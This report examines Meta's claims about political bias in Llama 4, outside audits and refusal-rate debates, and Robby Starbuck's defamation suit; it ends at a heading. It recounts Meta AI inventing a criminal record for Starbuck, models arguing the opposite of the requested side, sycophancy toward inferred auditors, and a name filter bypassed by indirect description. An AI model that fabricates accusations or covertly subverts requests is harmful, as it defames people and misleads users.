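# Meta's claims about political bias in Llama 4 and its appointment of Robby Starbuck as an adviser

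## What Meta claimed about Llama 4 and what it disclosed

Llama 4 is a family of large language models that Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released on 5 April 2025. A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it writes its answers by making these predictions. Meta wrote in its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), that all leading LLMs had historically leaned left, and that Llama 4 refused fewer political questions than its predecessor and took sides less often. Four months later Meta settled a defamation suit that Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, had brought over statements its chatbot made about him. Starbuck became an adviser to the company on political bias and factual errors in its AI.

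Meta's April figures cover political lean and refusals, where the model declines a request, but none of them measures accuracy. Political lean is a tendency for a model's answers to favour one side, as judged by a stated test. A hallucination, a false statement that a model makes up and presents as fact, can occur in an answer with no political lean.

### The model and the chatbot

Meta released the weights of two versions of Llama 4, Scout and Maverick. Weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who accepts the licence can download them and run the model with their own instructions. Meta AI, the company's chatbot in WhatsApp, Messenger, Instagram and on the web, began running on Llama 4 on the day of the release.

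*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) makes the same distinction between model and assistant. The model is what comes out of training. The assistant is the model plus everything the developer adds around it, including filters and a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message and shape the reply).

The software around a model can by itself change how a product handles politics, since a filter can block a question that the model would have answered. Llama Guard 4, a filter that Meta offers to developers, sorts content into 14 hazard categories, including elections and defamation. In its model card for Llama 4 (the technical sheet that accompanies a release), reproduced in NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* (2025), Meta tells developers not to deploy the models in isolation. Test results for the downloadable model therefore may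 not apply to Meta AI.

### How developers can shift political answers

In Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025), Vaibhav Srivastav of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, described the main ways to steer a model. A developer can choose which texts go into training and how much each source counts, reward preferred kinds of answer in later training, and write a system prompt.

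Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in raw text. If one political side wrote more of that text, the model learns from more of that side's language.

Post-training then teaches the model how to answer and what to decline. Timoneda gives the example that a model fresh from pre-training, when asked "What is the capital of France?", may well continue with a question about Germany. Developers correct this by training on questions paired with good answers. They also have people rank several answers to the same prompt, then train the model to give answers like those ranked highest. Someone has to write the rules for ranking, and for political questions those rules determine which questions have a right answer, which are matters of opinion, and when the model should not weigh in.

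Political bias can enter here without anyone intending it. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) suggests that the people who label answers may follow the cultural norms around them or guess at what their employers want.

System prompts can change a model's behavior without retraining. *Position is Power* (2025) compared models' responses when a fact about the user appeared in the system prompt and when it appeared in the user's message. When a user wrote "I am a Christian", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku described heterosexual people in secular terms. When the same information was in the system prompt, the model's description referred to God's design. Moving information about a user's politics between the system prompt and the user's message also changed how negatively a model described people of other political affiliations.

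Companies disclose only part of all this, and so, as Timoneda notes, an outsider usually cannot tell which step produced a given answer.

### The claim that all leading models leaned left

Meta discusses bias in a few sentences near the end of a long announcement about architecture and benchmark scores. It says it is well known that all leading LLMs "historically have leaned left" on debated political and social topics, and attributes this to the training data available on the internet. Meta says it wants to remove bias from its models and have Llama understand and "articulate both sides" of a disputed question. It also wants Llama to answer questions, respond to different viewpoints without passing judgment, and not favour some views over others. Meta rates Llama 4 as significantly better than Llama 3 in these respects and comparable to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

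Meta cited no research for its claim that models lean left, but a good deal of research has found the same lean. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models with the default prompts of earlier audits, and all six answered more like Democrats than Republicans. However, the paper's main finding is that models infer who is asking from hints in the prompt and adjust their answers to that person, so the default prompts are not a neutral test. Meta's claim that "all" models leaned left is also too broad, since Axios pointed to a 2023 study in which an earlier Llama gave the most right-wing authoritarian answers.

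Meta's explanation of the cause is partly right, as far as anyone can check. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled six open training sets and sorted the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Most were neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set, by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one in the pre-training data. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data had an average correlation of 0.88 with those of the models trained on it. This correlation does not prove that the data caused the models' stances, and the study did not include Llama.

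The skew was much larger in the two post-training sets, at roughly 4.5 and 6.3 to one. This weakens an account that mentions only the internet, because developers select post-training data themselves. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also suggests that post-training contributes to the skew. In three families of open-weight models, the versions tuned to follow instructions were clearly to the left of the versions with only pre-training, which were near the political centre.

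The two studies differ on how much lean exists before post-training. Ceron and colleagues found that most of the models they tested that had only been pre-trained already leaned in the same direction. Such models often ramble or ignore instructions, which makes them hard to question, and *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* warns that this noise could make them look more neutral than they are. Most likely, the pre-training text produces a lean and post-training often strengthens it, in which case developers' own choices would be part of the cause.

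Nobody outside Meta can settle the matter for Llama 4 itself. The model card lists public and licensed data, public posts from Instagram and Facebook, and people's conversations with Meta AI, but doesn't give the proportions.

### Refusals and unequal refusals

Meta's first result is a refusal rate, the share of test questions that a model declines to answer. Meta reported that the rate on debated political and social topics fell from 7% in Llama 3.3, the previous release, to below 2% in Llama 4. Critics disputed whether fewer refusals are an improvement, but this result describes the models' behaviour most clearly of the three because Meta gave figures for both releases.

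A model's refusal rate depends on what counts as a refusal. Most studies count only an explicit "I can't help with that". Timoneda also counts a reply that discusses the question without taking a position. Meta says it wants a model that lays out both sides. A model trained to do that would have a low refusal rate by the usual count but could have a very high one by Timoneda's. Meta did not say which count it used.

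The second result concerns unequal refusal, which means answering a request from one political side while declining the matching request from the other. Meta said Llama 4 did this on less than 1% of a set of debated questions and called the model "dramatically more balanced" in this respect, but did not give the figure for Llama 3.3.

These two figures leave a lot unspecified, as a hypothetical test of 1,000 paired prompts shows. The two requests in each pair are alike except for political side, such as a speech for stricter gun laws and a speech against them. A refusal rate below 2% means the model refused fewer than 40 of the 2,000 requests, and an unequal-refusal rate below 1% means it refused just one of the two requests in fewer than 10 pairs. Two imaginary models could both meet these limits by refusing both requests in 15 pairs and just one request in 9 others, for 39 refusals each.

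| Hypothetical model | Conservative requests refused | Liberal requests refused | Refusal rate | Unequal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 20 of 1,000 | 19 of 1,000 | 1.95% | 0.9% |
| One-sided | 24 of 1,000 | 15 of 1,000 | 1.95% | 0.9% |

Both models match what Meta published. In the one-sided model, all nine unequal pairs go against conservatives, or against liberals if the two columns are swapped. If chance alone decided which side lost each pair, all nine would fall on the same side about once in 256 tries. Readers could therefore have learned a lot from a count by side, but Meta did not give one.

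The published figure does limit how many pairs could have been treated unequally. Nine pairs in a thousand is not many, and most people who used either hypothetical model would never notice a difference. The nine would matter more if they were all on the same subject. If the test had included 20 pairs on immigration and all nine were among them, the model would have treated the two sides differently almost half the time on that subject.

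The example also assumes that Meta's percentage is a share of pairs, which is the natural but not certain reading. If Meta meant a share of refusals, the standard would be far stricter, and with 39 refusals even one unequal pair would exceed the limit.

### Strong political lean

The third result is the hardest to interpret. Meta reported that Llama 4 responds with "strong political lean" on a contentious set of political or social topics at half the rate of Llama 3.3 and at a rate comparable to Grok's. Meta said it had more work to do and would keep reducing the rate.

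Meta published neither rate, so a halving could mean a fall from 40% of answers to 20%, which would affect nearly everyone who asks about politics, or from 2% to 1%, which few would notice.

The measure also counts only strong lean. If post-training turned a hundred strongly left-leaning answers into a hundred mildly left-leaning ones, the rate would fall even though all hundred still leaned left. The figure does not show which way the answers lean either. Meta's statement would hold if the old model's strongly leaning answers all leaned left and its successor gave half as many, all leaning right.

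A model's average position can also hide its political lean on particular topics. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) placed 43 models on the same scale as American legislators, judges and voters. Models that looked moderate overall often combined strongly liberal positions on some topics with strongly conservative ones on others. The paper avoids the term "political bias" because bias means distance from neutrality, and nobody has a good definition of political neutrality. Meta's promise to eliminate "overall bias" has the same problem, and its post does not say what an unbiased answer would look like.

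Meta's claim that Llama 4 was "comparable to Grok" adds little. Meta gave no rate for Grok and did not name the version it tested in the spring of 2025, and Grok has changed since. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version had stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservative ones.

### What Meta withheld

Nobody outside Meta can repeat the test. The company did not release the questions or say how many there were, whether people or another model judged the answers, or how it distinguished a strong lean from an ordinary one. It also did not say whether the figures are for Scout or Maverick, or what system prompt the model used in the test.

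The version matters because a Maverick different from the public one was in circulation that week. Meta's post quoted a high score on LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots, for an "experimental chat version". The software developer Simon Willison at first took this for the released model, then corrected himself in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (2025). *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a technical summary by people outside Meta despite its title, labels the political figures as developer-reported and cautions that results may differ with the system prompt, safety layers and further training.

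Such a test is not difficult to describe, and readers who know its design can at least dispute it. According to Timoneda, OpenAI's evaluation of political bias uses about 500 prompts, each written in five slants, and Anthropic's uses paired prompts that ask for opposing positions.

Meta also did not say what it changed in training to get these results. Its post outlines three post-training steps, in order: light training on example answers, reinforcement learning (the model tries out answers and training reinforces those that score well), and light training on preferred and rejected answers. It discusses these steps in terms of reasoning, coding, mathematics and images, not politics. In the model card, Meta describes a strong push to cut refusals of harmless prompts, and training against "preachy and overly moralizing language". Those changes could well account for part of the drop in political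 refusals, though Meta does not make the connection. NVIDIA's copy of the card includes none of the three political-bias figures.

The *Meta Transparency Report*, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models issued in December 2025, gave Meta 31 out of 100 points for disclosure. Meta got no points for code and prompts that would let others reproduce its evaluations, or for a policy on what its models may do. It also got none for the mix of source types in its training data, its instructions to the people who write training examples, or its training stages and their aims. The zero for training stages looks harsh, given the outline in the April post. None of the 100 points deals with political bias, and the report does not examine Meta's three figures, so it is evidence about Meta's disclosure habits but not about the test.

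### The suggested system prompt

Stanford CRFM gave Meta a point for publishing a system prompt. The prompt appears in *Llama 4*, a page of Meta's developer documentation, which says that a good system prompt can reduce false refusals and "preachy" language.

The prompt casts the model as an expert conversationalist and tells it never to lecture people to be nicer or more inclusive. It lets the model write essays and tweets in whatever voice or perspective the user wants, and does not require it to be respectful when the user asks for something rude. It forbids phrases that imply moral superiority, such as "it's important to" and "it's unethical to". Near the end, it tells the model "do not refuse political prompts". The model card's version refers instead to prompts about political and social issues, and adds that the model can help users find information as well as express their opinion.

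Meta calls the prompt a basic template for developers to adapt. Developers can rewrite it or leave it out, and Stanford CRFM noted that the downloadable model appears to have no built-in prompt. The template also doesn't show what instructions Meta AI runs on.

The prompt does not show how Meta trained the model either. Willison said that prompts like this one sometimes reveal behaviour left over from training, and an instruction not to refuse political prompts makes most sense for a model that still refused some. That is a reasonable guess, but a developer might equally add the line as a precaution.

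The template covers only part of the goal in Meta's post, because it has no instructions about presenting both sides or about accuracy. A model that follows it will write a one-sided tweet for any user who asks, and Meta has not said whether its test would score that tweet as strong political lean or as a helpful response. Meta also has not said whether it used the template when it measured refusals. If it did, the refusal rate of below 2% is partly due to a sentence that any developer can delete.

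## What outside tests and critics found in Llama 4's political answers

Meta claimed that leading models had leaned left and that Llama 4 was more balanced than its predecessor, Llama 3.3. Research supports the first claim fairly well. The second is harder to check because few tests include Llama 4, and most of those compare it with rival models rather than with Llama 3.3.

### The left lean of leading models

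Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then had 10,007 Americans compare the anonymized answers two at a time. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) reported that both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as biased toward Democratic views. People rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, they thought nearly every model's answer leaned left, according to Stanford's business school.

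That study also bears on Meta's statement that Llama 4 took sides about as often as Grok. Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University, writing for The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, note that the study found Grok 3's answers highly slanted to the left. If Meta used Grok 3 for its comparison, Llama 4 took sides about as often as a model that Americans saw as left-leaning.

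*Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025), a German study, reached a similar result with a different method. It used the Wahl-O-Mat, an official online tool that shows voters how closely their views on a list of statements match each party's. The researchers put its 38 statements to open models, including Llama 2 and Llama 3. They turned each model's party matches into imaginary seats in parliament, then placed the model on a scale where 0% means equal agreement with all five parties and 100% means every seat goes to the party furthest to one side.

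All the models scored left of zero, by an average of 9% for those with 7 or 8 billion weights, 14% for those with 32 billion, and 22% for the largest. These distances are rough because the scale spaces the parties evenly and puts the Greens in the middle. Llama 3 models were on average three percentage points further left than Llama 2 models of similar size, so Meta's models may have been drifting left before Llama 4. The study tested the models without a chatbot's extra layers and did not include Llama 4.

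Political lean varies a good deal between models. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found closed models markedly more progressive on cultural questions than open-weight models, which include Llama. A 2023 study from the University of Washington, Carnegie Mellon University and Xi'an Jiaotong University placed an early Llama at the right-wing authoritarian end, while ChatGPT, according to Axios, gave the most left-leaning answers.

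### Quiz answers and ordinary requests

Much of this evidence comes from questionnaires written for people. Exler and colleagues told each model to answer yes, neutral or no, and added "Never explain yourself!" Few users ask about politics that way. Small changes in how the questions are asked can also change the answers a lot. For example, one model in the study answered "neutral" to 21 of the 38 statements in German and to none in English.

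Researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave seven chatbots two quizzes for *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* They used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and places a person on an economic and a social scale, and a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center. Grok had moved clearly to the right on the first quiz since earlier testing, but the second classified it as an "establishment liberal." When a chatbot declined to choose, the researchers repeated the demand up to five times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes then chose an answer but described its choice as arbitrary. Such answers are weak evidence of how the same model would summarize a tax bill.

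In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) considers many of these studies poorly designed but thinks that so many matching results must reflect a real lean. That inference is weaker than it seems, because studies with the same format can share the same error. The American study is better evidence because its raters still saw a lean when they read answers to realistic questions that didn't force a choice.

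### Training data as the cause

Meta blamed the lean on the training data available on the internet. Exler and colleagues also think the data is the most likely source, though they are not certain, and Brookings points to the large share that comes from Reddit and Wikipedia. Hagendorff argues instead that the lean enters mainly in post-training, when developers reward answers for being harmless and honest.

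Greene and Shapiro turned news headlines into 264 yes-or-no questions and asked four models to write social media posts arguing each side. When asked for a "no" post, OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3 argued "yes" instead 22% of the time, compared with 3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Greene and Shapiro reason that large commercial models probably learn from much the same text, so the companies' design choices must explain most of the gap. That premise is plausible but unconfirmed, and the test included no Meta model.

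Grok provides a blunter example. In July 2025 it named misinformation and disinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. Elon Musk called the answer idiotic and promised a fix. According to Brookings, a new version named low birth rates instead the next day, which was too soon for the model's training data to have been rebuilt. In the American study, instructing models to be neutral was also enough to make their answers seem less slanted.

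### Llama 4 beside Llama 3.3 and its rivals

*The Hidden Bias* (Löhr, Yuan and Färber, 2025) is the most direct check on Meta's claim of improvement because it tested both Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout. The study gave the Political Compass Test to eight bare models and scored the answers from −1 to +1. On economic questions, where −1 is furthest left, both Llamas scored −0.917, tied with DeepSeek-R1 at the left end of the group. On social questions, where −1 is most libertarian, Llama 3.3 scored −0.814 and Llama 4 Scout scored −0.612.

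Llama 4 moved toward the middle on one scale and did not move on the other. This neither confirms nor refutes Meta's claim that strongly slanted answers had fallen by half, because the models could only agree or disagree with each statement, even if they had learned to lay out both sides.

Brookings tested the free version of Llama in a chat window, the closest any of these studies came to measuring Meta AI's political lean. The researchers found that mainstream chatbots other than Grok still leaned left, with no meaningful shift toward conservative answers. Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Axios in April 2025 that Meta's announcement was "a pretty blatant ideological play" for the Trump administration's favour. She may be correct about the motive, but there is no sign in these quizzes that Llama moved to the right.

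The most detailed test of Llama 4's balance came from a competitor, Anthropic. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics in American politics, with requests for essays, stories, jokes and analyses. For each pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether one answer was better or both were similarly helpful. The score is the share of pairs that it judged similar.

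| Model | System prompt in the test | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 97% |
| Grok 4 | xAI's | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic's | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's | 94% |
| GPT-5 | None | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta's | 66% |

Anthropic ran Maverick with Meta's system prompt, presumably the published template, so it tested the model with those instructions, not the Meta AI assistant.

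A third of Llama 4's pairs of answers were uneven, but the score does not show which side got the better answers. As Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* explains, only the verdict "similarly helpful" counts toward it. A model could lose points by favouring the left or the right, or by writing well one time and badly the next. Llama 4 was weaker than the other models tested, with Meta's best entry 38th on LMArena in June 2025, so erratic writing could account for some of the gap in scores.

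Anthropic also had a stake in the outcome. It published the test while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic chose the questions, used its own model to grade the answers, and gave Claude a system prompt with instructions to be balanced on political topics. But two competing models scored slightly higher than Claude, and Anthropic released the questions and grading rules so that anyone could rerun the test.

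Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 regraded answers to 250 prompts and differed from Claude more on Llama 4 than on any other model. GPT-5 accepted some pairs that Claude marked as uneven, in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people disagree. The 66% therefore depends partly on how severely the judge treats evasive answers, though a user who asked for an argument and got a platitude would probably agree with Claude.

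Even taken at face value, the score is compatible with Meta's claim of progress, because Anthropic did not test Llama 3.3, which might have done worse. The score fits poorly with Meta's claim that Llama 4 is level with Grok, but Grok 4 is newer than the version Meta could have used in April.

### How often Llama 4 refuses

Llama 4 also had the highest refusal rate in Anthropic's test, at 9%. The two Claude models refused 3% and 5% of requests, and Grok 4 refused almost none. Meta reported a rate below 2% for Llama 4. Both of Llama 4's figures could be accurate, because Anthropic used its own prompts and graded each reply by how far it engaged with the request, so an evasive, unhelpful reply could count as a refusal.

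Another test nearly reversed the ranking. The Future of Free Speech (2025) sent eight models 64 lawful but controversial prompts in August and September 2025, on subjects such as reparations for slavery, transgender athletes and the origin of COVID-19. Grok 4 answered all of them, Llama 4 95%, GPT-5 80% and Claude Sonnet 4 73%. Claude answered all 24 requests for arguments but refused some of the 40 requests for Facebook posts.

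Anthropic tested newer Claude models, which explains some of the reversal. The mix of requests probably matters as much, because a refusal rate depends on the questions as well as the model. The think tank tested the models through an API (a connection for software that bypasses the chatbot). It then tried 12 of the prompts in each company's chat interface and found similar refusal rates, but 12 prompts are too few to show much about Meta AI.

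For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms, asked ten models in March 2026 to write protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and leaders. Llama 4 Maverick was the only Meta model. The Board used an API, turned off the hosting companies' optional safety filters and gave every model the same short system prompt, so these results, too, are for the bare model.

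Llama 4 refused none of these requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, but 30% of those about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, where the authorities enforce laws against criticizing them. It wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and none of the five against Xi Jinping. Across all ten models, the average refusal rate was 14% for the first group of countries and 34% for the second. These results show that refusals can vary widely by subject, but they don't measure a left or right lean.

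The Board also asked Llama 4 for yes-or-no opinions, such as whether the user should support a given government. It almost never refused. It recommended supporting the authorities in the United States, Britain, Chile and Taiwan, and whenever it answered about the authorities in the five restrictive places, it advised against supporting them. These are political judgments, even if many people would agree with them. Meta wants Llama to refuse less and also to take sides less, but a model can't easily do both on a question like this.

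Neither the Board nor any of the other testers included a Meta model newer than Llama 4 in their tests.

### The objection from false balance

GLAAD, an LGBTQ rights organization, told Axios in April 2025 that Llama 4 was referring to conversion therapy in some answers. The term covers attempts to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. GLAAD called this "both-sidesism" that puts junk science on a level with established research. The usual name for the fault is false balance: presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. As an argument against Meta's policy, the objection has four premises:

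1. On some questions the evidence strongly favours one answer.
2. People fight politically over some of those same questions.
3. A model that learns to present both sides of contentious issues will give the weaker answer equal standing.
4. Equal standing misleads readers, and some of them will come to harm.

Conversion therapy fits the first two because all major medical, psychiatric and psychological organizations have condemned it, as GLAAD pointed out, and it remains a political issue. There is also a danger to readers, particularly a teenager asking a chatbot for advice.

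A model can present both sides without giving them equal standing. For example, it can describe what supporters of conversion therapy believe and add that the evidence is against them. GLAAD's observation does not show that Llama 4 failed to do this. Axios' report includes no prompts, no count of answers and no comparison with Llama 3.3, and a reference to the practice could have been a warning. GLAAD's observation is a reason to run a proper test, but it does not establish that Meta's new approach caused the problem.

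Hagendorff makes a broader version of the argument and quotes Meta's statement as an example of what worries him. He argues that a model could look politically neutral by giving fringe claims equal weight, but that this would make it less honest. He cites research in which training models to be more truthful on factual questions also moved them left. From this and the aim of avoiding harm, he concludes that a harmless and honest model must lean left.

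The conclusion is too strong. Two people can accept the same facts about abortion or taxes and still disagree because they weigh liberty, life or equality differently. The American slant study focused on such trade-offs, and its raters saw a left lean there too, which respect for evidence cannot explain.

Meta could therefore reply that a model should present both sides where people disagree about values and follow the evidence where the facts are settled. Two of Meta's competitors have put similar principles in writing. Anthropic wants Claude to offer several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* treats one-sided coverage as bias only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist".

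Meta's wording does not distinguish issues where the evidence is lopsided from other contentious issues. Its post refers to "debated" topics and to "both sides of a contentious issue", and an issue is contentious whenever enough people argue about it, whatever the evidence. Meta's unpublished instructions to its trainers may make the distinction.

Separating questions of fact from questions of value is also hard in practice, because one prompt can easily include both. Whether conversion therapy works is a question for research, but whether the law should forbid a consenting adult to seek it is partly a question about liberty.

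Tests for balance can miss false balance. Anthropic's judge checks whether the two answers in a pair are similar in evidence and persuasiveness, so a model could earn full marks by making a bad case look as strong as a good one.

### Whether fewer refusals are an improvement

Jesse Dodge, a senior researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, objected to Meta presenting Llama 4's lower refusal rate as an achievement. He told Axios that refusals are an important part of making a model usable to many people, and said, "I don't know why they would advertise that it refuses a lot less." A lower refusal rate could mean that a model answers more harmless questions, or that it helps with more requests it should decline.

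The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, argues that chatbots should answer more questions. Hundreds of millions of people now use them to look things up and to write, and the think tank says that models quietly narrow what people can find out and say if they refuse to engage with lawful but unpopular opinions. It accepts that companies need safeguards against incitement and child abuse material, and asks that the rules be clear and proportionate. The Oversight Board adds that other companies build products on the same few models, so a tendency to refuse can spread to all of those products.

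How much a refusal matters depends on what the user wants. Brookings suggests that models should decline some kinds of political prompts more often, such as requests to rate Democrats and Republicans. A user loses little by not getting the model's own verdict. Someone who wants help writing a speech or a flyer for their own cause loses much more, especially if the other side gets that help. Llama 4 did badly by this standard in the Oversight Board's test, where it freely judged governments but refused to write a flyer against Xi.

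A model can also accept a request without doing what the user asked. In Greene and Shapiro's test, all four models accepted every request, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek sometimes argued the opposite of the case they were asked to make. Both would still have had a perfect score if the test had counted only explicit refusals.

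## Robby Starbuck's defamation lawsuit against Meta

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist who lives in Tennessee, sued Meta over false statements of fact. According to Fortune, he is known for campaigns against companies' diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs.

Starbuck's lawyers filed the complaint, *Starbuck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), in Delaware Superior Court on 29 April 2025. It gives Starbuck's account, which was never tested at trial because Meta settled that August.

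### What Starbuck alleged

Starbuck traces the dispute to 5 August 2024, when he was campaigning against Harley-Davidson's DEI policies. He said a dealership posted a Meta AI screenshot on X to attack him. In the screenshot, Meta AI, then running on Llama 3.1, linked him to the QAnon conspiracy theory and placed him at the riot of 6 January 2021, when supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol. Starbuck says he was in Tennessee that day. When he questioned Meta AI himself, its answers also alleged a misdemeanor arrest and described him as a white nationalist.

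Starbuck notified Meta the same day, in an X post tagging Mark Zuckerberg and other executives and in a letter from his lawyers to Meta's chief legal officer. The letter demanded a correction, a public apology, an investigation and compensation. Over the next week, Meta AI kept repeating the story to other people. Its response to Jim Hanson, the president of a Washington think tank, included the claims that Starbuck had filmed inside the Capitol and that a House committee had used the footage.

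Meta's outside lawyer, Michelle Visser, gave a fuller reply by phone on 23 August. According to Starbuck, she said Meta had made "enhancements" to prevent inaccurate answers about him and that Meta AI's disclaimer covered the possibility of errors. She also said other AI tools had given similar answers and that Meta considered the matter closed.

In December 2024 Meta AI told one of Starbuck's relatives that photos and videos showed him at the riot, and told a colleague that he had faced a misdemeanor charge. By 11 April 2025 it was answering typed questions about him with "Sorry, I can't help you with this request right now."

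That month Starbuck asked Meta AI, without giving his name, who had changed DEI policies at IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply. It named him, and its answer to his next question mentioned his "involvement in the January 6th Capitol riot". Around 21 April, Meta AI's voice feature told a colleague that Starbuck had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor over the riot and had promoted Holocaust denial.

### Blocking a name and correcting a model

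The April answers are consistent with Meta having put a filter on Starbuck's name. Such a filter checks typed questions for certain words and doesn't change the model itself. Someone can get past it by describing Starbuck without naming him, and a voice feature may not use it. Meta AI also wrote his full name in the answer about the riot, so Meta apparently wasn't checking answers for his name, at least in that conversation. This is inference, because the complaint includes no technical explanation from Meta.

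Correcting the model is harder because there is no single entry to delete. Starbuck argues that Meta left the lies in its "training data", but a model can produce a false claim that appears in no document it learned from. Deleting a document also doesn't change a model that has already been trained. A developer can train the model further on correct answers, or have the chatbot search reliable sources before it replies. Neither is certain to work for every wording of a question.

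Starbuck cites answers from ChatGPT and Grok as proof that Meta could have checked. Both chatbots searched news reports and public records, found no evidence that he was at the riot, and identified Meta AI as the source of the error. But they gave these answers after his dispute with Meta had become public, so the answers don't show what either chatbot would have said in August 2024 and don't refute Visser's statement that other tools had made similar claims. Starbuck suspects that any such tools got the story from Meta AI. A chatbot that searches the web could pick up a post within days, but one that relies only on its training is much less likely to do so.

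Blocking Starbuck's name was still better than doing nothing, since a refusal is less damaging than an invented criminal record. But Starbuck objected that the block made people wonder what he had done to get his name banned. It also meant Meta AI would decline a question about him but perhaps answer the same question about one of his opponents.

### Political bias or factual error

Starbuck's lawsuit lists six false statements of fact: that he was at the Capitol riot, took part in it, promoted it, filmed inside the Capitol, was arrested for or charged with a misdemeanor, and pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct.

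The errors share a political direction, because nearly all of them tie a conservative to the far right or to the Capitol riot. This may be because a model can connect an activist with people and events that often appear in texts about similar activists. If Meta AI invented crimes about conservatives more often than about liberals, that would be evidence of political bias. A fair test would ask the chatbot the same questions about matched activists on both sides and count the false accusations. Starbuck offers no such comparison. Researchers have found that models' opinions lean left, but this doesn't establish that the models make more false accusations against conservatives.

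The voice feature came closer to expressing a political view. Starbuck asked it what businesses should do given what it had just said about him, and it recommended hiring someone with "more inclusive values". When he asked whether he was fit to be around children, it said that authorities should consider removing his parental rights. He was asking for judgments based on false claims, and Bloomberg Law's *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?* (2025) notes that Meta AI shapes its text around the prompt and the user's apparent intent. He did not sue over this advice.

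Starbuck does not allege a political motive in the complaint. The passage that comes closest lists changes he had hoped to negotiate, including bipartisan checks that training data would not produce "disproportionate false information about any political ideology". He also warns in the complaint that Meta's conduct could harm any consumer, whatever their politics. He went further in public, blaming human programming rather than hallucinations, according to Public's *Robby Starbuck*.

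According to the complaint, Henry Rogers, whom Starbuck identifies as Meta's head of public policy, sent him a message on 4 April 2025 asking for help publicizing changes to company policy. Starbuck cites this as a sign of callousness because he had been complaining about Meta AI for eight months. The message also suggests that Meta's policy staff saw him as a useful ally before he sued, which fits poorly with the idea that Meta was hostile to his politics.

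The case provides little evidence about Llama 4, which Meta released eight months after the first false answers. Meta AI had begun using Llama 4 by the voice conversation on 21 April, but Starbuck doesn't identify which model the voice feature used.

### The legal questions

A defamation plaintiff has to show publication, meaning that the false statement reached someone else, so Meta AI's answers to Starbuck himself don't count. He sued over six conversations Meta AI had with other people: four with colleagues, one with a relative and one with Hanson. Meta could have argued that people close to him knew the claims were false, or were only checking what the chatbot would say. The dealership's post is better evidence that a stranger took the story seriously, but it is not one of the conversations he sued over.

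Meta might also have invoked Section 230, a US law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. On 9 August 2024, an email from a Facebook support address told Starbuck's lawyer to contact "the party responsible for posting the content". That advice makes no sense for text that Meta's own chatbot wrote. In their discussion *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the legal scholars Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer say that Section 230 does not cover AI-generated content.

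Disclaimers were a more promising defence for Meta. If a chatbot carries a warning that it makes mistakes, a court may decide that a reasonable reader would not take its answer as fact. A general warning is less persuasive when the answer describes a specific charge and includes a claim that reports or video support it, as Meta AI's did.

Actual malice would probably have been the hardest point for Starbuck to prove. A public figure must show that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A chatbot doesn't have knowledge in the legal sense, so the question is what the responsible people at Meta knew. Unlike a newspaper article, which an editor can read before it is printed, Meta AI's answers reach users without anyone at Meta reading each one first.

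Starbuck responded to this problem by arguing that Meta had notice. All six conversations took place after 5 August 2024, when Meta learned that its chatbot was making false claims about him and might make them again. Meta could reply that it investigated and made changes, and that failing to fix the chatbot is not the same as recklessness.

Both sides could use the dates in the complaint. Starbuck lists seven notices to Meta, all sent between 5 and 16 August 2024, and none after Visser told him about the improvements. Meta could therefore say it believed the problem was solved. But it later blocked his name, which suggests that someone there knew the first fix had not worked. Internal messages about the block would have been important evidence, but the parties settled before a trial could reveal them.

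### Walters v. OpenAI

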